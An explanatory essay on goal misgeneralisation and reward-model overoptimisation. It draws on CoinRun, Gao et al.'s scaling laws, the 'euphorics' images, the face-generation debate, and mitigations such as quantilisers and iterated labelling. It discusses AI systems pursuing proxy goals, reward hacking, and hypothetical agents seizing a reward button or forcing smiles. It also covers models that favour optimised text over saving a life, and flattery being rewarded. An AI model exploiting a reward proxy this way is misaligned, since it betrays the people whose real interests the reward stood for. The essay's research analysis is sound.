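Researchers can specify the goal of a simple video game exactly and still get an agent that pursues a different one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which it starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin.

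In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. This could be worse than losing the abilities, since an agent that can no longer jump won't get far with any goal.

The reward was correct throughout, because the agent received it only for reaching the coin. Similarly, even if the first machine in Hibbard's design recognised happiness perfectly, the second might learn to pursue something that had merely accompanied happiness in training. This gives some support to the LessWrong commenter who doubted that anyone could turn a clear concept into a goal.

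Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made agents far more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level in training, and the trained agent handled coins in any position. These fixes were easy because the researchers knew which two goals to separate.

The agent had learned two different substitutes for the coin, one in the actor, which chooses its moves, and one in the critic, which estimates how much reward is coming. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. If it had shared the critic's substitute, it should have stayed beside the wall. Inspecting the critic would therefore have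 given the wrong answer about what the agent was pursuing.

The substitutes differed from game to game. Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of cases. Agents that earned rewards for opening chests, and needed a key for each one, kept collecting keys they had no use for when there were more keys than chests. Similarly, an agent that learned to tell jokes because jokes made people happy could keep telling them when they no longer had that effect, such as at a funeral.

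*CoinRun* (2023) applies the idea behind HappyFaces to this game. An agent called ACE explores levels with randomly placed coins, without reward information. It finds that "go right" and "get the coin" both fit its earlier rewards, and a person can then choose between them. The standard agent did only 3.63% better at getting the coin than a crude program that always moves or jumps to the right, possibly just because it avoided more monsters and lava. With one human answer, ACE's advantage over the crude program was more than four times the standard agent's.

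### Rewarding an agent for making someone smile

*Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning* (2019) describes a reward function trained on spontaneous smiles, which helped drive an agent's exploration so that it could learn other things. Alignment researchers have also debated a thought experiment in which smiles are the goal of training. A person watches a powerful agent through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever the agent makes them smile. Training continues until the agent is generally intelligent, and the question is what it will then try to do.

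A common answer is that the agent will kill the person and press the button for ever. Another is that it will paralyse the person's face into a smile. Both answers assume that training gives the agent a single goal, and one that people already have a word for.

Neither assumption follows from how reinforcement learning usually works. In the most common methods, the reward adjusts the network after the agent acts, strengthening whatever computations came before it. The agent doesn't look up the reward when choosing an action. If a joke leads to a button press, the agent becomes more likely to tell jokes when somebody is nearby. Enough training of this kind could produce a large collection of habits for different situations, with no overriding aim. Researchers who hold this view still expect something to go wrong, but they don't claim to know what. They also think it would be very hard to train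 an agent to maximise only the number of happy people, since it would probably end up pursuing stranger quantities as well.

Others expect a few simple goals to replace the habits. They argue, much as in the case for simplicity bias, that a general problem solver with a handful of goals takes less space in a network than thousands of separate habits. Critics reply that a compact network could just as well contain a procedure for generating goals to suit the situation. Searching afresh before every action would also be slow, so even a good planner would store habits that had worked. People seem to use both planning and habits, which suggests that habits and goals are not strict alternatives.

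An early habit may also persist because it works well enough. An agent that is slow to abandon whatever has earned rewards would still soon switch to a method that earned ten times as much, but it might never try one that earned 1.1 times as much often enough to switch. If its jokes brought in 90% of the available reward, it could keep telling them even after it understood the button. This protection would weaken once the agent could plan well enough to compare the two methods deliberately.

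A pretrained language model would start with more knowledge, because it has processed many texts about reward buttons and machines that seize them. It could try for the button without first discovering it by accident, and a single success would reinforce the attempt. But at the start, this knowledge alone would not make the model pursue the button. Most people know that certain drugs act on the brain's reward system but don't organise their lives around getting them.

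Some researchers tell such stories only to argue that nobody can yet rule out the paralysed smile, or something equally bad that is harder to imagine. This claim is weaker than predicting smileys and much harder to refute. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a researcher who works on aligning reward-trained agents admits to having no good plan for doing so, and doubts that anyone else has one.

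The debate about habits applies less well to Hibbard's own machine. He wanted it to predict people's future happiness and use those predictions as values. Such a machine would use a learned score to choose its actions, so it could find that smileys score highly even if it had never been rewarded for making one.

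## What happens when a learned happiness score is maximised

An ordinary classifier sorts the photographs people give it, so its mistakes matter only as often as they come up. A machine that maximises the classifier's score, as Hibbard's second machine would, searches for whatever scores highest, including things the classifier scores highly by mistake.

Suppose the machine can bring about any of a million scenes. The classifier scores 999,999 of them correctly, on a scale from 0 to 10, but gives a heap of tiny smiley faces 50. The machine will choose the smiley faces every time because they score highest, even though builders who test the classifier on 1,000 scenes chosen at random have a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong.

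Scores that are too low usually do less harm, because the machine can choose some other happy scene, but they matter if they follow a pattern. A reward model is a network trained on human judgements, and its scores help to train another system. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that some reward models for pictures wrongly give low scores to richly detailed images. An image generator trained on those scores would presumably learn to leave detail out.

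### How true quality rises and then falls

Researchers use the term overoptimisation for raising a proxy's score so far that the thing it stood for stops improving or gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the standard measurements at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model's score as the true quality of a reply. They had this model label which of two replies was better in 90,000 comparisons, and trained much smaller reward models on those labels. Then they optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the score the large one gave its replies.

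The simplest way to optimise is to have the language model write n replies and keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. The more replies there are to choose from, the further the chosen ones move from what the model normally writes. Gao and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and took its square root as the distance d:

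d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The gain in true quality followed a simple curve:

gain = d(a − bd)

Here a is how fast quality improves at first, and b is how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b. If a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gain peaks at d = 5, and by d = 10 the chosen replies are no better than unselected ones.

| Distance d | Replies to choose from | Gain in true quality |
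|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | about 10^44 | 0 |

These values of a and b are illustrative. Nobody could sample 200 billion replies to one prompt, and the largest experiment sampled 60,000, a distance of about 3.2. A less reliable reward model fails much sooner. With b = 0.25, the peak comes at about 150 replies and the gain is gone at 24 million.

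The researchers proposed the curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality held up for longer. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(a − b ln d), with different values of a and b. It peaks at 37% of the distance at which the gain falls back to zero, instead of halfway. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of a reply.

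Gao and colleagues think two different things are going on. The first is noise. If the proxy is the true quality plus a random error, and both follow a bell curve, then only part of any gain in the score is real:

real share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If true quality and the error in the score vary equally, half of the gain in the score is a gain in true quality. That is disappointing but not dangerous, because true quality still rises whenever the score does.

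The researchers mostly blame the eventual fall in quality, which this kind of noise can't explain, on replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model may learn that longer is better without limit, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. Yudkowsky's smileys would be a failure of this second kind. Bigger smiles might go with more happiness in every labelled photograph, and the machine would then apply that rule to things unlike anything in the photographs.

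A language model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion, and its true quality peaked at almost the same distance. This was surprising and reassuring, because a more capable system might be expected to find the reward model's mistakes sooner. But the researchers tried only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate the reward model. They warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

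### What more data buys

The most informative recent work asks how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{ln M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence, or d². At first the gain rises in proportion to d, as in the earlier experiments. Once K reaches about ln M, further optimisation brings no more benefit and may do harm.

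The theory behind this treats each possible reply as having a hidden quality, drawn at random from a bell curve. M comparisons can involve at most 2M replies and give no information about the others, so the optimiser can do no better than find the best of those 2M. The quality of the best reply rises very slowly as the number of replies grows. The best of 1,000 random draws is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million is only about 4.9.

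Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of the human. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation and held for all three sizes, with or without noise in the labels.

Choosing the candidate with the highest happiness score out of n uses a KL divergence of about ln n, and M comparisons support a divergence of about ln M. A builder who collects ten times as many comparisons can therefore usefully search only about ten times as many candidates, whereas a superintelligence might consider vastly more candidates than people could ever label.

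I would not extend the theory that far, though, because it assumes that knowing the quality of one reply doesn't help predict the quality of another. A robust concept is useful because it applies to cases nobody has compared. Someone who understands happiness doesn't need to have seen a molecular smiley to know that it isn't happy. The good fit shows that small reward models behave roughly as the theory predicts when they score ordinary chatbot replies. We don't yet know whether the limit would also apply to a much better model.

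### Images that models prefer to a cure for cancer

The nearest thing to a real smiley-face experiment comes from research on whether AI systems have something like wellbeing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) describes "euphorics", which are images and texts that researchers optimised to be as attractive as possible to a particular model. Richard Ren, one of the researchers, told Gioino for *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (2026) that they optimised only for which of two options the model preferred.

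*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the research paper, explains how the images were made:

1. The researchers start with an image of random noise.
2. They work out which small change to each pixel would raise the model's preference for the image.
3. They make all those changes at once, and repeat the process 500 times.

For the model Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, the preference score began at about −2, passed the best natural image's score after about 75 steps, and levelled off near +4.5.

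The finished images still look like noise to people, but one model described kittens, baby pandas, hearts and smiley faces, and another described a "vibrant illustration of a smiling woman holding a laughing baby". When the researchers had models rank the images alongside 644 written descriptions, the images ranked above at least 97% of the descriptions, including the news that cancer had been cured.

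The images also affected models outside the comparisons. After seeing them, models rated their wellbeing at 6.5 out of 7 on average, up from 5.3, and wrote more cheerfully. In another test, a model chose repeatedly among four options without knowing in advance what each would show. Three models picked the option that led to euphoric images 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Their scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed, so the images had not simply confused them.

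The experiment measured what the models themselves preferred. Nobody asked them whether a person in the image was happy, so although the result looks a lot like Yudkowsky's prediction, it doesn't test their concept of human happiness. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that the preferences might express actual feelings, or the models might be playing a character and representing what a helpful assistant would feel.

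Even so, the experiment shows how maximisation can go wrong even when the concept is rich. A happy baby is a sensible thing to like, but the model's vision is mistaken and detects a laughing baby in an image that has none. A machine with an excellent concept of happiness could fail in the same way if it judged happiness through a camera and could produce whatever pattern its vision network mistakes for happy people, which would not even look like smileys to us.

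The same project also produced readable texts. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one model to write descriptions that another model would choose over almost anything else. The description written for Qwen 2.5 72B resembles an ordinary person's idea of a perfect afternoon, with sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, fresh bread, a loved one's hand and a warm cup of tea.

The difference probably comes from how the researchers searched. They could set each pixel of an image to any value, and almost all possible images look like noise. They generated the texts with a language model that had started out writing ordinary prose, so that search stayed much closer to things people might write.

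Everything in the euphoric texts is good, but the models gave them too much weight. The Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* notes that models preferred inputs about cosy afternoons to curing cancer and, in contrived settings, chose euphoric text over saving a human life.

Researchers could test the original dispute by having a model pick which of two pictures shows the happier person, optimising an image so that the model picks it, and showing the result to people. If the image looked like noise or a cartoon, the model's concept of happiness would have failed as a target for optimisation, even if the model sorted ordinary photographs well.

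### The argument about generated faces

Grace used faces to argue for optimism. Yudkowsky had written that human value is fragile, because if a machine's goal leaves out one part, such as boredom, its ideal future might repeat a single perfect moment for ever. Grace answered that faces could be called fragile too, since a face without a nose looks wrong, yet programs that learn faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might forget it, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. Her evidence was a website of computer-generated portraits. She once saw one made of neon green goo, but nearly all of them look like real people.

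A critic replied that if you ask a machine for the most face-like image possible, it does not look human. That set off a long argument about what "most face-like" means. There are at least three candidates:

- a typical image from a program that generates faces
- the image that such a program is most likely to produce
- the image that gets the highest score from a program that judges whether something is a face

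The most likely outcome can differ from a typical one. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. In 1,000 tosses, the most likely sequence is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads, and nobody will ever see the all-heads one. Similarly, one participant claimed that the most likely essay under a language model would be a single word, perhaps repeated over and over. With faces, however, another participant set a generator's random inputs to their most likely values and got a perfectly normal face.

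The critic's defenders said that only the third candidate matters for a machine with a goal. Someone who wants a really good essay wants the one that scores highest for quality, not the most likely one, so they need a measure of quality that still works at extreme scores. A face generator's success is no evidence that a learned measure would work there, because the generator never has to find the highest-scoring face.

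Grace's defenders had two replies. The first was that her claim was about learning. They said people once feared that a machine would miss an essential part of a complicated concept, and that face generators show this fear was exaggerated. I think this is right, and it counts against a simple version of the faciness prediction. But it leaves open what happens when a machine optimises for the concept.

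The second, more ambitious reply was that a machine could perhaps plan the way a diffusion model generates images. A diffusion model starts with noise and removes it in steps, and a classifier can steer those steps towards a particular kind of image, such as smiling faces. The diffusion model keeps the image realistic while the classifier makes it the right kind. The planning machine would similarly combine a model of realistic futures with a model that rates how good they are. It would then look for a good future among plausible ones, rather than for the highest score anywhere.

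The critics agreed that this works for faces, but they thought it works because faces are common in the training images. They predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces, then steered with a face classifier, would produce strange and nightmarish results. Many of the futures people hope for are also unlike anything that has happened. A machine that has to stay close to the familiar may be unable to reach them, and if it doesn't have to, the learned score must be reliable in unfamiliar situations.

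By the end of the debate, the two sides were describing different machines. A good model of human happiness may be enough for a system that generates typical examples. But Hibbard's machine would choose its actions by their predicted scores, so the critics' argument applies to it unless its builders limit its search for high-scoring actions.

### Classifiers trained to resist being fooled

Ordinary image classifiers are easy to fool, but adversarial training can make them harder to fool. A program makes the small change to each training image that most increases the classifier's error. The classifier then trains on the altered image with the original label. This teaches it to ignore many faint patterns that mean nothing to people.

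In 2019, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT took a single classifier trained in this way and adjusted images to raise its score for a chosen category. The results were recognisable animals and objects, whereas the same procedure with an ordinary classifier tends to produce something like noise. So whether the highest-scoring image looks right depends partly on how the classifier was trained, and the critics' claim about the most face-like image does not hold for every classifier.

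Adversarial training has limits as a remedy. The researchers began each search from a blurry pattern of colours typical of the category and restricted how far it could go, so they did not search all possible images for the highest score. The training also protects mainly against the kinds of small change it used, and it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures. Even when a search produces a realistic smile, that smile may not indicate happiness.

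In 2025, Alexander Bukharin and colleagues applied the idea to language. They trained a model to find poor, unusual replies that a reward model scored highly, then added those replies to the reward model's training data. This made the reward model harder to exploit.

Using a search program to find borderline cases during training partly answers Yudkowsky's point that builders can't list them all beforehand. People could easily label a molecular smiley "not happy" once the program had found it. The approach works only if the search during training is about as thorough as the one the finished machine will carry out. People would also still have to agree on how to label harder cases, such as a person on a permanent euphoria drug.

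### Limiting the search

Builders can also keep the imperfect score and optimise it less. Jessica Taylor proposed one version in 2016, called a quantiliser. The machine ranks the actions that people might ordinarily take by score and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%, rather than always taking the highest-scoring action. This makes any kind of action at most 100 times as likely as it ordinarily is. If one ordinary action in a billion would lead to smileys, the machine takes such an action at most once in 10 million times.

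The guarantee is weaker for a machine that acts often, because that risk adds up to almost 10% over a million independent actions. It also does little to prevent bad actions that are already fairly common. If one in 500 ordinary ways of cheering someone up involves a drug, and the score favours drugs, up to a fifth of the machine's choices could involve one. Limits of this kind work much better against bizarre outcomes like the smileys than against forced smiles and drugged pleasure.

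Companies that train chatbots often subtract a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It kept the model from going as far past the peak but did not improve quality at any given distance. They say this result may depend heavily on the training settings. They also note that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while barely changing the measured distance (the KL divergence), so a short distance doesn't guarantee familiar behaviour.

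Comparing the scores of several reward models can expose errors in one of them. Suppose three models give a scene 9, 2 and 1. A cautious machine would use the lowest score, or ask someone when the scores disagree. The euphoric images are some evidence that this could work, because an image optimised for one model had little or no effect on another. But images that fool one ordinary classifier often fool others too, and a machine that maximised all three scores together would be searching for scenes that all three wrongly score highly.

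Finally, builders can keep updating the score. They optimise for a while, collect fresh labels on whatever the system now produces, train a new reward model and carry on. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement learning curve implies if k equal rounds replace one long one. The gain increases by

b × d × ln k

If a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single round has lost all its gain by d = 7.4. Four rounds covering the same total distance would give a gain of about 5.1, nearly four times the best a single round could achieve. The researchers derived this formula but didn't test it. It assumes that each new reward model is as reliable in its new territory as the first was at the start, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

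New labels also repeat any mistakes the labellers keep making, as when ChatGPT's users kept rewarding flattery. But updating with new labels, as in Hibbard's 2004 revision, is a strong defence against smileys if the corrections keep up with the machine.

The website Grace cited used a generator trained in competition with a second network, which classified each face as real or generated. One participant in the argument predicted that if the second network stopped learning while the generator continued, the faces would soon turn strange. Hibbard's machine would be in the same position whenever it found new ways to raise its score faster than people could label the results.
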